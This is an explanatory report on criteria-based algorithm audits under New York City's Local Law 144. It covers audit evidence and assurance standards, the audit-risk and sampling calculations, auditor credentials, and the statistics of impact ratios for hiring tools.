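# Criteria-Based Algorithm Audits: What They Test and How They Differ from Technical Testing

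## What an algorithm audit is

An algorithm audit examines an automated system, or the organisation responsible for it, and reports the findings to people who could not have examined it themselves. Companies, regulators, academics and journalists use the word "audit" for quite different activities. In a criteria-based audit, the kind that suits a law or a formal standard, an independent outsider decides whether the system meets a published set of requirements.

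*Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a set of slides from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), describes a case in which human reviewers pick ten applicants to interview, and résumé-screening software then removes those who are not a "good fit" before anyone schedules the interviews. An outsider would want to know whether the software removes women, or black applicants, more often than other people. An applicant cannot tell, having seen only one decision. An employer considering the software has little to go on except the vendor's assurances. The vendor could probably work out the answer from its customers' records, but its word alone is weak evidence because it also wants to sell the software.

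An audit involves three parties. The auditee is the organisation whose system and claims come under examination, here the vendor or an employer that uses the software. The auditor does the examining. Then there are the people who rely on the result, such as applicants, prospective buyers and the city's enforcement staff. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, take this arrangement from financial auditing, where investors, lenders and regulators rely on an accountant's opinion of a company's books. What those readers gain is called assurance: justified confidence in something they have not checked. (All six authors work for BABL AI, a company that has sold audits of this type since 2022, so they have a commercial interest in the model they recommend.)

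An audit has four elements: subject matter, criteria, evidence and an opinion. The subject matter is what the audit is about, and it must be defined precisely, as a particular version of the software used by particular employers over a particular period. The criteria are the conditions that the subject matter has to meet. "The software shall be fair" is a poor criterion because two competent auditors could disagree about whether it was met, whereas "the vendor shall disclose the selection rate for each sex" leaves little room for disagreement. Evidence is what the auditor gathers to decide whether the criteria are met, such as hiring records, internal documents, interviews and test results. The opinion is the auditor's formal conclusion. Financial auditors choose among four standard opinions, including a "disclaimer of opinion", in which the auditor withholds a conclusion and explains why.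 Algorithm auditing has no universally accepted equivalent.

### Kinds of audit, and their neighbours

In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the digital-rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) notes that people often use "auditing", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, and that this ambiguity leads them to expect the wrong things from each other.

One common way to classify audits is by the auditor's relationship to the auditee. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself, as banks do when they evaluate their own models under guidance from the US Federal Reserve. In a second-party audit, the examiner has dealings with the auditee, typically as a customer, such as an employer that inspects a vendor's software before signing the contract. In a third-party audit, the examiner is outside the customer-supplier relationship and has no stake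 in the result. Accounting firms do this for company accounts, and Lam and colleagues put government inspections of food and drugs in the same category.

A vendor can bring in an outside team to study its software without any safeguard against conflicts of interest, and the result may well be called an audit. Lam and colleagues group such work with self-assessment, because using outsiders does not by itself give the public a reason to trust the finding.

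Journalists and academic researchers also investigate algorithms, usually without the company's cooperation. A well-known example is ProPublica's 2016 investigation of Amazon's pricing algorithm. Scholars often cite such work as exemplary auditing, though the journalists usually call it analysis or investigation. Lam and colleagues keep it separate from auditing in the accountant's sense because the investigators have no formal access to the system and have a different purpose. Investigators publicise a fault so that the company has to fix it or face public scrutiny, while an accountant's kind of audit is meant to give its readers "comfort".

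Bogen grades assessments by independence and gives the top grade to people who choose their own questions and word their own findings without constraint, as outside investigators can. Verification by a credible and "reasonably disinterested" actor gets the middle grade. A commissioned third-party audit seems to belong there, since the auditee has agreed in advance what the auditor will look at. Bogen's other scale measures breadth of inquiry, from an open-ended search for possible harms to the analysis of a single harm with a fixed metric. A criteria-based audit sits near the narrow end. Narrow findings are easier to act on, but an auditor whose criteria concern sex and race has no particular reason to notice that the software gives lower scores to people who took time off to care for a parent.

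A risk or impact assessment is meant to find problems of that kind, and organisations mostly carry it out on themselves. It produces an open-ended list of the harms a system could do, ranked and with reasons. Someone assessing the résumé software might write down that it penalises career breaks, that it misreads foreign degrees and that recruiters stop opening the résumés it ranks low, and then argue about which of these matters most. Such a list has no pass or fail result, whereas an audit has to end in a determination, because people who did not take part need to know whether to buy the software, fine the vendor or take no action.

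### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues call their version of the criteria-based audit a "criterion audit". In it, an independent external auditor evaluates an algorithmic system against criteria to determine whether it meets the requirements of a "normative framework", meaning a law, a regulation or a standard. The criteria are verifiable conditions, and the system must satisfy all of them to count as compliant. "Independent" can mean that the auditor has no contract with the auditee, or that strict safeguards against conflicts of interest apply where the auditee pays the fee.

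They attach four conditions to the definition:

1. The criteria must be standardised and open to the public. A reader can make little of a "pass" without knowing what the auditor checked.
2. The audit must measure compliance with a normative framework, or give assurance against one. This keeps the scope narrow enough for people to compare one audit with another, and it supplies the material from which the auditor builds the criteria.
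3. Auditors must have standardised training and accreditation, and must answer to professional rules on ethics and quality.
4. The auditor or auditee must disclose the results, at least in part. The disclosure may leave out trade secrets and security details, but it has to contain enough for a reader to understand whether the system complied.

The third condition was largely an aspiration in 2024. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that auditors then learned mostly on the job and that training courses had only begun to appear. Few audits at the time can therefore have met their full definition.

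The second condition also has a drawback, because an audit against a law can be no more demanding than the law itself. An auditor can correctly certify that a system meets the legal requirements even when those requirements do little to prevent harm. Lam and colleagues concede this and give New York's hiring law as their example.

### Direct assessment and indirect verification

An auditor can reach an opinion in two ways. In direct assessment, the auditor personally does the testing or risk assessment. The rules under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which requires a yearly "bias audit" of automated hiring tools, give an example. An employer wants software to screen résumés and schedule interviews, and asks the vendor for an audit. The vendor gives an independent auditor applicant records it has collected from several employers. The auditor then calculates the share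 of applicants the software selected from each sex, racial and ethnic group, including 667 of 1,390 men (48 per cent) and 555 of 1,181 women (47 per cent).

In indirect verification, the auditee does the tests and assessments, and the auditor checks their quality and truth. With the same software, the vendor would calculate the selection rates and submit them with supporting documents, and the auditor might never use the software directly. The auditor would then ask, for instance, why the vendor had counted an interview rather than a job offer as the favourable outcome, and might watch the vendor's staff rerun the calculation.

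Lam and colleagues base their procedure on the indirect route, verification, though they grant that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. They argue that verification is more efficient when the auditee has a capable internal team and dozens or hundreds of algorithms to assess. They also argue that it helps independence, because auditors who run the tests themselves lack the distance to judge how rigorous those tests were. The independence argument has some force, but an auditor who only verifies depends on the auditee for nearly everything else, including which data the test used and which documents exist. Verification is also cheaper to provide on a large scale, which matters when the people recommending it also sell it.

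### What Local Law 144 requires

New York's City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city began to enforce it on 5 July 2023, after the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had written detailed rules. An employer or employment agency may use a covered tool for hiring or promotion in the city only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, the employer has published a summary of the results, and candidates who live in the city have had at least ten business days' notice that the tool will assess them. The employer is responsible for meeting these conditions. A vendor may commission an audit for its customers to rely on, but it is not responsible if no audit is done. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

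New York City's law covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to produce a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation. Under the city's final rules, a computer must have had at least some part in choosing the inputs and their weights, so a filter that a recruiter wrote entirely by hand is not covered. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which the rules limit to three situations: the output is the only factor in the decision, it weighs more than any other single factor, or it overrules a conclusion that people reached by other means. The "good fit" software in DCWP's slides is an example of overruling. A score that counts only as much as a recruiter's own rating, and cannot override it, is not covered.

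Screening counts as an employment decision even when a human makes the final choice. Searching a résumé bank for people to invite to apply does not count, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

At a minimum, the audit must report each group's selection rate, or its scoring rate if the tool gives scores, and an impact ratio that compares this rate with the highest group's rate. It must report these figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The groups come from a federal reporting form for employers and do not include age or disability.

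The audit should use historical data, meaning records from the tool's actual use. Several employers may pool their records, but an employer may rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The employers need not have been filling similar jobs, according to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). A hospital could rely on data mostly from warehouses, provided it added its own.

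An auditor may use test data, meaning any data other than records of actual use, only when the historical records are too few for a "statistically significant" audit. For example, an agency that has used a tool for only six months may have too few records. The published summary must then explain why the auditor used test data and how the auditor or vendor obtained it. DCWP has set no threshold for statistical significance and no standard for test data, which leaves much to the auditor's judgment, but it forbids auditors to use software to guess candidates' sex or race.

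The employer publishes a summary of the audit in the employment section of its website, or behind a clearly labelled link there. The summary includes the audit date, the data source, each group's number of applicants, rate and impact ratio, the number of people whose sex or race was unknown, and the date the employer began using the tool. The auditor may leave a group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data out of the impact ratios, but must justify the omission and still report that group's numbers. The employer must keep the summary up for six months after it last uses the tool.

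An independent auditor must not have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor must not work for the vendor or an employer that uses the tool, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

### Lawful use without a pass

Local Law 144 does not require a tool to perform well. Nor does it require an employer to stop using a tool when the audit seems to show a disparate impact, meaning a markedly worse outcome for one group than for another. According to DCWP's guidance, the law "does not require any specific actions" in response to the results.

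In a second worked example in the City of New York's rules, software scores applicants for "culture fit". Three-quarters of the Hispanic men score above the median of the whole sample, but only a quarter of the Asian women do, which gives the women an impact ratio of 0.33. The groups are tiny, with sixteen men and twelve women. An employer who commissioned this audit, posted the numbers and sent out the notices would have met every requirement of Local Law 144, and that law would not prevent it from continuing to use the software.

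Federal, state and city laws still prohibit discrimination, and DCWP refers complaints of it to the city's Commission on Human Rights. This suggests a more charitable reading of the missing pass mark. Bogen points out that lawmakers sometimes require companies to measure disparities so that someone can later challenge them under civil rights law. On that view, the bias audit documents the facts, and a court or commission decides whether the law was broken. But Lam and colleagues object that the rules go into detail on disclosing impact ratios without requiring anyone to address the bias those ratios reveal.

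The New York bias audit only partly meets the four conditions set by Lam and colleagues. There is a law to audit against, and the required calculations and the summary are public, but the law requires neither accreditation nor an audit opinion. Lam and colleagues provide an opinion anyway, based on criteria they derived from the law. They also added requirements for the auditee's governance and risk assessment, which the law does not mention but which they consider preconditions for a trustworthy bias calculation. A hiring tool that passes such an audit has met the auditor's criteria, but the city has not approved it, and the law would have allowed its use even if it had failed.

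### The rules in 2026

The duties appear to have stayed the same through 2026. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), a lawyers' briefing from August, describes the same annual audit, published summary and notice. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, DCWP's page for the rule, gives 5 July 2023 as the effective date and shows no later version. The Council passed *Local Law 25 of 2026* (City of New York, 2026), which orders a study of how these tools affect employees but does not change the audit requirement.

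The pressure to comply with New York City's Local Law 144 has changed more than the law's text. The state Comptroller criticised DCWP's enforcement in December 2025, and the agency has since gained a new commissioner, a larger budget and more staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November client alert, tells companies to expect more aggressive investigations and to inventory their automated hiring tools now. Connecticut's new statute, which takes effect in October 2027, takes its framework from Local Law 144, but as Cunningham and Witt explain, it relies on notices to applicants and employees and does not require a bias audit.

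## How auditors verify an organisation's claims

An auditor who takes the indirect route starts with the auditee's claims. Suppose the vendor of the résumé-screening software writes, "We tested the tool for bias in March." The auditor has to work out whether the test took place, whether it covered the version now on sale, and how far to trust its results.

Two accounts of how auditors verify claims about hiring tools come from the same company, BABL AI. Lam and colleagues set out a five-step procedure, on which BABL AI bases the New York audits it sells. The company's *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools*, a case study on the British government's website, describes what it does with its clients. Both accounts therefore describe a product the company sells. They are good evidence of what its auditors set out to do, but neither reports how often the auditors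 caught a false claim.

### From scoping to certificate

Before an audit, BABL AI asks prospective clients a series of questions to find out whether they have tested their tools enough to qualify, and it offers guidance to those that need more preparation. This saves money and embarrassment, but companies that would have failed may never enter the audit, so a high pass rate would be weak evidence about hiring tools in general. The auditor may also later judge testing that its own guidance helped to shape, and the accountants' code of ethics lists "self-review" among the threats to independence. BABL AI does not say how extensive its guidance is.

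The auditor next scopes the audit, using a questionnaire or staff interviews to learn what the system consists of, how people use it and whether it has already been tested for bias. For the résumé software, this stage would establish which version the audit covers and whether employers can change the cut-off below which the software removes an applicant.

The auditee submits documents for each criterion, in BABL AI's case through a client portal. An auditor reads them, asks for more if they are insufficient, and may interview employees or third parties. The auditor then forms a provisional view on each criterion, assuming that the documents are true.

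The verification stage tests that assumption. Lam and colleagues suggest choosing methods according to the nature and importance of the evidence, such as examining official communication logs or watching the auditee's staff repeat a calculation. BABL AI's auditors inspect documents, interview staff about how they reached the bias and risk results, watch selected analytical procedures, inspect samples of the test data, and question the people responsible for oversight. Submission and verification can overlap, since logs and database queries may arrive with the first batch of documents.

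BABL AI then gives one of three opinions: Pass, Minor Remediations or Fail. None of them matches the accountant's disclaimer of opinion. This may be because most of the detailed requirements begin "Evidence shall", which puts the burden of proof on the auditee. A vendor that ran its March test but kept no record of it would presumably fail, as would a vendor that never ran one.

The public report should contain at least the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. Lam and colleagues also list what readers need to interpret these: what the audit left out of scope, a description of the algorithm, a statement on the auditor's independence, the level of assurance and a summary of the work. The auditee may see a draft, but only to correct factual errors and important omissions. In practice, however, BABL AI drafts a public report only if the regulator requires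 one. Otherwise, the results may go only to organisations that are buying the system.

The last step is a certificate that records whether the system passed or failed against the law in question. It describes the system as it was when audited, and will not change if the vendor retrains its software a month later. Under the usual assurance rules, an auditor must respond to facts that come to light after the report's date but has no duty to look for them.

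### What makes a criterion usable

Before accepting the work, the auditor has to decide whether the criteria can support an opinion at all. BABL AI's auditors follow, "where applicable", the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote this standard for assurance about things other than historical accounts, such as a sustainability report or compliance with a law. Suitable criteria have five characteristics:

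- Relevance: the resulting information helps its intended readers to make a decision. An employer choosing software can use an impact ratio but learns little from the number of tests the vendor ran.
- Completeness: the criteria omit nothing that could reasonably be expected to change those readers' decisions.
- Reliability: different auditors in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results.
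- Neutrality: the criteria do not tilt the result. One that let the vendor report whichever month looked best would fail.
- Understandability: the intended readers can follow the result.

Lam and colleagues require the latest bias analysis to be less than a year old when the audit starts, with an exception for tools that have had no recent major update. Any two auditors with the same dates should agree on whether an analysis is less than a year old, whereas a requirement to "test regularly" would be too vague.

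Under ISAE 3000, auditors presume that criteria are suitable if they come from a law, or from a recognised expert body with a transparent process, unless something indicates otherwise. This presumption doesn't cover criteria that a firm develops for itself or for sale. BABL AI's New York criteria combine requirements drawn from Local Law 144 with the company's own requirements on governance and risk assessment. Criteria that come from a law can still leave gaps, since a tool can pass under Local Law 144 without any test of how it treats disabled people.

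The intended readers must also have access to the criteria. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that a company can work backwards from published criteria and produce whatever paperwork will satisfy them. They see no immediate cause for concern, though they offer no evidence either way.

### One claim, five kinds of evidence

BABL AI's auditors refer to *AS 1105*, a standard on audit evidence from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies. The board wrote the standard for company accounts, so software auditors have to adapt it to look for misstated impact ratios instead of misstated balances.

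AS 1105 calls for evidence that is sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency refers to quantity, and the auditor needs more evidence as the risk of error rises. Appropriateness refers to quality, which means the evidence must be relevant to the claim and reliable. Collecting more evidence of the same poor quality does not help, so ten emails from one manager about the March test are little better than one. Evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company or when the auditor obtains it directly. Originals are more reliable than copies, and a company's own data are more reliable if the company has effective controls over them.

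The vendor would probably begin with a document, such as a report dated 20 March with a table of impact ratios. The auditor can inspect it to establish what the vendor now presents as its March results and whether they cover the required groups. The date on the cover is weak evidence of when the report was written. Under AS 1105, auditors are not expected to be experts in authenticating documents, and they must investigate a document's authenticity only when something suggests that it is false or altered. An auditor could still look for traces that are harder to create afterwards, such as the emails that circulated the report or the server logs from the day of the test. Because these are also the vendor's records, the auditor should test whether they are accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to keep them so, before relying on them.

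An interview with the data scientist who ran the test can fill in what a written report omits, such as why the team used those employers' records, which records it discarded and who read the results. Separate interviews with two colleagues might expose a contradiction. But people misremember and may want to protect their employer. Under AS 1105, questioning a company's staff is not enough by itself to support a conclusion.

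The auditor might then watch the vendor's staff run the calculation again. If the program and the data file produce the same ratios as before, the reported figures follow from that file. Lam and colleagues describe this as "observing the re-performance of a computation", but under AS 1105 it is only observation, because reperformance requires the auditor to carry out the procedure independently and recalculation requires the auditor to check the arithmetic. Observation is weaker evidence because it covers only the moment observed, and people may behave differently when watched. A successful rerun in September cannot show that anyone ran the program in March, and it reproduces any faults in the data.

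To look for those faults, the auditor can draw records from the file and trace each one to its source, such as the original application and the decision that the software logged. This could reveal a rejected applicant whom the file lists as selected, or a woman whom it lists as a man. An auditor who picks suspicious records may find errors sooner, but cannot generalise from them to the rest of the file, as they could from a random sample. BABL AI lists inspecting samples among its procedures but does not give a sample size or a method of selection.

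Outside confirmation means that the auditor gets a written reply directly from someone other than the auditee. An employer that uses the software could confirm how many applicants' records it sent to the vendor, and when. Because the reply does not go through the vendor, the vendor would find it harder to falsify than a report or a rerun. If the vendor forwards an email from the employer instead, the auditor has to find out how the vendor received and stored it, and then test whether the vendor altered it or test the controls that should have prevented this. Even when the employer replies directly, it cannot confirm what the vendor did with the records, and it has a stake in the result if it needs a bias audit before it can lawfully use the tool. BABL AI says its auditors may contact third parties, but formal confirmation is not among the five procedures it describes.

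Having several kinds of evidence is useful partly because they may disagree. If the vendor's report gives one number of applicants and the employers' replies add up to another, AS 1105 requires the auditor to do further work to resolve the inconsistency and to consider whether it casts doubt on other parts of the audit.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

An auditor could do all of this for the March claim, or could only read the report and hold two interviews. Readers need to know which the auditor did, so ISAE 3000 distinguishes two levels of assurance.

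In a reasonable-assurance engagement, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively, for example that the impact ratios comply with the criteria in all material respects. In a limited-assurance engagement, the auditor accepts a greater risk and states the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the ratios are materially wrong.

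Limited assurance takes less work than reasonable assurance. The auditor may rely more on questions to staff and on broad comparisons, such as whether this year's ratios resemble last year's, and may examine fewer records or less detailed data. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must also understand the vendor's internal controls over its bias testing and evaluate their design. The auditor must then check whether the vendor has put those controls into practice, and asking the people in charge is not enough.

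Limited assurance ranges from just enough confidence to be "clearly more than inconsequential" to just short of reasonable assurance. A limited-assurance report therefore has to summarise the work and warn that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable-assurance engagement. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who comes to suspect a material error must pursue it until the matter is settled, even in a limited engagement. The standard also bars an auditor who cannot get enough evidence for reasonable assurance from relabelling the engagement as limited. The auditor must instead issue a qualified conclusion (one that holds "except for" the matter in question), issue a disclaimer or withdraw.

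Reasonable assurance is still less than certainty, because auditors test selectively, internal controls have limits, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. BABL AI says it aims for reasonable assurance, which is ambitious. An auditor may claim to follow ISAE 3000 only if it meets all the relevant requirements, including rules on ethics and quality control at least as demanding as those for accountants. The words "where applicable" leave it unclear how much of the standard applies to a given BABL AI audit, so a reader would have to judge from the summary of work in that audit's report.

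### The audit-risk model

Accountants have a simple model for deciding how much evidence they need. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines audit risk as the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion when the accounts are materially wrong. Three other risks determine it. Inherent risk is the susceptibility of a claim to material error before anyone applies controls. Control risk is the risk that the company's own controls fail to prevent or catch the error in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures miss it too. In its usual form the model multiplies them:

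audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose the auditor puts the inherent risk of a materially wrong impact ratio at 0.6, perhaps because the vendor merged records from several employers with different formats. The auditor thinks the vendor's reviewer would miss such an error half the time, so control risk is 0.5. The chance that a wrong ratio reaches the auditor is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. To bring audit risk down to 0.05, the auditor needs a detection risk of 0.05 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.17, which means the audit procedures can miss no more than one such error in six. If the vendor had no review at all, control risk would be 1 and the allowable detection risk would fall to about 0.08, or one in twelve. Of the three risks, the auditor can influence only detection risk, by doing more tests or better ones.

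The target of 0.05 is the chance that the ratio is wrong and nobody notices, not the chance that a ratio which passed the audit is wrong. In this example, if the auditor never rejects a correct ratio, 70 audits in 100 would pass a correct ratio and 5 would pass a wrong one. An employer who sees a pass would therefore face a 5 in 75 chance, or nearly 7 per cent, that the ratio is wrong.

AS 1101 does not itself multiply the risks, but an appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard on sampling, gives a more detailed version of the formula that divides detection risk between broad analytical checks and detailed tests. If the broad checks in the example would miss the error half the time, the detailed tests could miss it a third of the time. The appendix warns that the model does not include every factor, and the IAASB treats assessing these risks as a matter of judgment, not precise measurement.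 The inputs are the weak point, because an accountant can draw on long professional experience with inventories and unpaid bills, while an auditor of hiring software has much less basis for choosing 0.6 over 0.8. Choosing 0.8 instead would lower the allowable detection risk from one in six to one in eight.

### Sampling, and records that nobody submits

Sampling lets auditors quantify one part of detection risk more precisely. Suppose that 5 per cent of the records in a large file are wrong. Each randomly chosen record has a 0.95 chance of being right, so the chance that 59 are all right is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 0.05. A sample of 59 therefore gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong record. In a nearly identical example in AS 2315, an auditor who can tolerate a 5 per cent error rate may treat the remaining risk as acceptable after finding no errors in 60 items, but not after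 finding two or more. The size of the file hardly affects these calculations unless the file is very small.

A file can contain errors even if the auditor finds none in a sample. If 1 per cent of the records were wrong, a random sample of 59 would include at least one error only about 45 per cent of the time. The auditor would need to sample 299 records for a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

Whether a 5 per cent error rate is tolerable depends on which records are wrong. In New York City's worked example, the software selected 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, an impact ratio of about 0.98 for women. Five per cent of those 2,571 records is about 129. If 129 women listed as selected had actually been rejected, the true ratio would be 0.75. Under a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. An auditor who used the 5 per cent threshold from accounting could therefore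 miss an error large enough to reverse the finding.

All of this assumes that the auditor has the whole file. Suppose the software screened and rejected another 400 women, and the vendor left them out. The women's true selection rate is then 555 of 1,581, and the impact ratio is 0.73. But because every record in the vendor's file is correct, the auditor would find no errors in a sample of 59 or even in all 2,571 records.

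AS 2315 describes the same problem in accounting, where sampling the recorded items cannot reveal the omitted ones. Accountants call this non-sampling risk, and a larger sample does not reduce it. The audit-risk formula does not help either, because the appendix that sets it out assumes that non-sampling risk is negligible. An auditor could try to allow for concealment by raising the detection risk, but the size of the increase would depend on the vendor's honesty, which the formula cannot estimate.

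Auditors can find missing items by sampling from a source that would include them. To look for unrecorded sales, an accountant samples shipping documents instead of the sales ledger. An auditor of the résumé software could take names from the employers' own applicant lists and look for them in the vendor's file, or ask the employers for their totals and find that they add up to 2,971. Both methods work only if the employers' lists are complete and the auditor knows about every employer.

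ISAE 3000 also requires the auditor to ask the auditee for a written statement that it has supplied all the relevant information it knows of. A refusal is a warning sign, and a false statement may have consequences for whoever signed it. However, the statement is still only evidence of what the auditee claims.

BABL AI acknowledges in its case study that companies "can still lie, hide problems, or modify testing results" without its auditors being able to tell, and that its procedures aim to prevent this but do not eliminate the problem. This limitation matters most for indirect verification, where the auditee chooses what goes into the portal. BABL AI considers it a benefit to clients that an audit requires only detailed and verifiable documentation, with no integration with their technical systems, but this also makes it easier for a client to leave something out.

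### Training, certification and judgment

An auditor's ability to notice that 400 people are missing depends a good deal on training. Lam and colleagues want auditors to learn standard audit processes and quality control first, drawing on existing accounting standards, and then technical testing and risk management. By 2024 several organisations had begun to offer similar training. ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI systems, ran courses and certified auditors for particular laws. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) trained assessors for its own certification scheme, and BABL AI sold a certificate course for algorithm auditors.

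BABL AI's auditors hold ForHumanity's certificate for New York bias audits and follow its code of ethics. Shea Brown, BABL AI's chief executive and a co-author of the 2024 paper, also co-wrote ForHumanity's 2021 report on those audits. ForHumanity's certificate may well reflect real knowledge, but it gives outsiders less assurance than one from a body with no ties to the firms whose staff it certifies.

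In 2025 a larger body, the international IT auditors' association ISACA, launched its Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) credential. Candidates must already hold an auditing qualification. ISACA at first accepted its own Certified Information Systems Auditor credential, the Certified Internal Auditor credential and the US accountant's licence (CPA). It widened the list later that year, as it announced in *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites*. According to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*, holders must keep the underlying qualification active and complete ten hours of AI education each year.

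ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* assigns 46 per cent of the 90-question exam to AI operations, which includes data management, testing techniques, security threats and the supervision of AI systems. Governance and risk account for 33 per cent. The remaining 21 per cent, or about 19 questions, covers audit planning, sampling, evidence collection, data analytics and reporting. This weighting makes sense for qualified auditors who mainly need to learn about AI. It would suit data scientists less well, because they are more likely to need training in judging evidence. The published outline mentions bias once, as an example of what to consider in a model's input data, so the credential does not guarantee that its holder can evaluate a bias analysis. BABL AI instead uses only auditors who have carried out bias and risk assessments for other clients.

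Auditors still need judgment, even with these credentials. Lam and colleagues found little discussion in the field of how auditors should handle grey areas, and their own criteria contain many. An auditor has to decide whether a justification is "appropriate" or a risk assessment "sufficiently rigorous", and experts still disagree about which mathematical definition of fairness to use. Auditors must also judge whether an error is material. An error of 0.02 in an impact ratio hardly matters when the ratio is 0.95, but it could matter a great deal when the ratio is 0.81.

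An auditor's hardest decisions are about whether the organisation is being honest. Suppose the auditor asks for the server logs from a March test and the vendor replies that it deletes all logs after 90 days. Under AS 2315, auditors of financial controls should generally count an item they cannot check as a failure, and should consider why they could not check it. Even if a criterion requires the logs, the auditor still has to decide whether the vendor deleted them under an ordinary retention policy or never ran the test.

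## The statistics of a disparate-impact analysis

Even when the auditor is satisfied that the vendor's file is complete and its records are accurate, the vendor's choices in calculating impact ratios from those records can change a ratio more than most errors in the data would.

### Rates and ratios

A tool that accepts some candidates and rejects others has a selection rate for each group:

selection rate = candidates in the group selected ÷ candidates in the group assessed

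A tool that only gives scores has no such split, so New York City's rules use the median, the score that divides the whole sample in half:

scoring rate = candidates in the group who score above the sample's median ÷ candidates in the group assessed

Either rate then goes into the same formula:

impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the highest rate of any group

Suppose the résumé-screening software selects 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 800 women. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.25, and the women's impact ratio is 0.25 ÷ 0.30, or 0.83. Under the four-fifths rule, only a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, so the software meets the rule.

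Even a tool that treated men and women identically would rarely select exactly the same share of each, so the vendor also needs to know whether luck could explain the gap. The two-sample z-test compares the gap with the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of candidates, and p is the overall rate, which is 500 of 1,800, or 0.278. The denominator is 0.0212, so z is 0.05 ÷ 0.0212, or about 2.35. Statisticians conventionally call a difference significant when z is beyond 1.96 in either direction. If the software treated the sexes alike, a gap this large would occur in only about 2 of every 100 samples. The gap is therefore hard to attribute to chance, even though the software meets the four-fifths rule.

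In a small sample the two measures can disagree the other way. If the software selects 6 of 12 men and 4 of 12 women, the impact ratio is 0.67, well below the line, but selecting one more woman and one fewer man would make it 1. The z-test is unreliable with so few people, so statisticians use Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as six to four among all the ways of choosing ten of these 24 people. Only a five–five split is more even, and it has a 32 per cent chance, so the p-value is about 0.68. This means an impartial tool would produce a gap at least this big more than two-thirds of the time.

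If 600 of 1,200 men and 400 of 1,200 women were selected, the ratio would still be 0.67, but z would be 8.3. With 100,000 people in each group, selection rates of 0.30 and 0.29 give a z of 4.9, although the ratio is 0.97, which is close to parity. The ratio measures the size of the gap, while the test measures how hard the gap would be to explain by chance, which depends heavily on the number of candidates.

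### Criteria Q.A to Q.H

Lam and colleagues wrote criteria Q.A to Q.H for this part of a New York audit. Most of them require the auditee to state and justify a choice rather than prescribing an answer, and the auditor judges the justification.

Q.A concerns how the vendor defines the tool. Hiring products often have several automated components. One might extract a work history from the résumé, another score it, and a third remove everyone below a cut-off. The vendor chooses which of these to analyse. If the component that reads the résumés drops foreign degrees before the scoring starts, an auditor should reject a definition that covers only the scoring model.

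Under Q.B the vendor chooses the dataset and must show why it is appropriate. The city's conditions for using test data also apply, though they are easy to abuse. The records must fall within a year of the start of the analysis. Local Law 144 itself is looser, and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, object that a company could use data from anywhere and any period. The population breakdowns in some published audits made them suspect that the data did not come from New York. They recommend using data from the past twelve months and from hiring relevant to the city. Both work for Eticas.ai, which sells software for these audits. Lam and colleagues' criteria limit how old the data can be but not where it comes from.

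An auditor should also check how the vendor has combined its records, because the city lets employers with very different jobs pool their data. Suppose 200 men and 800 women apply for warehouse jobs, and the software selects 60 per cent of the men and 45 per cent of the women. For office jobs, 800 men and 200 women apply, and it selects 20 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women. The women's impact ratios are 0.75 and 0.5. In the pooled data, however, the software selects 280 of 1,000 men and 380 of 1,000 women, so it appears to favour women. This is Simpson's paradox, and it arises here because most of the women applied for the jobs that were easier to get. An auditor who knew that the file mixed such jobs could reasonably reject the pooled ratio and ask for separate ones.

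Q.C covers the demographic categories. The analysis must include at least race or ethnicity and gender, and the vendor must disclose which other categories it left out and how it determined each candidate's group. An analysis would fail if it presented a table of racial groups without saying where the data came from, or if it inferred race from surnames without explaining and justifying the method. The criterion allows inference even though the city's FAQ forbids it. Lam and colleagues explain that city officials, in a public question session and later exchanges, suggested that inferred categories might be acceptable in test data.

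Under Q.D, a vendor that reports selection rates has to define the favourable outcome and defend any cut-off. It must also list every setting a customer can change, identify the ones that affect who gets through, give their defaults and disclose the settings used in the analysis. The cut-off matters because the same difference in scores produces different ratios at different cut-offs. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, with the women's slightly lower. A lenient cut-off that passes 90 per cent of men and 81 per cent of women gives a ratio of 0.90. If an employer raises the cut-off until only 20 per cent of men pass, about 11 per cent of women will pass, and the ratio drops to 0.53. An auditor should reject an analysis at the lenient setting if most customers use the strict one.

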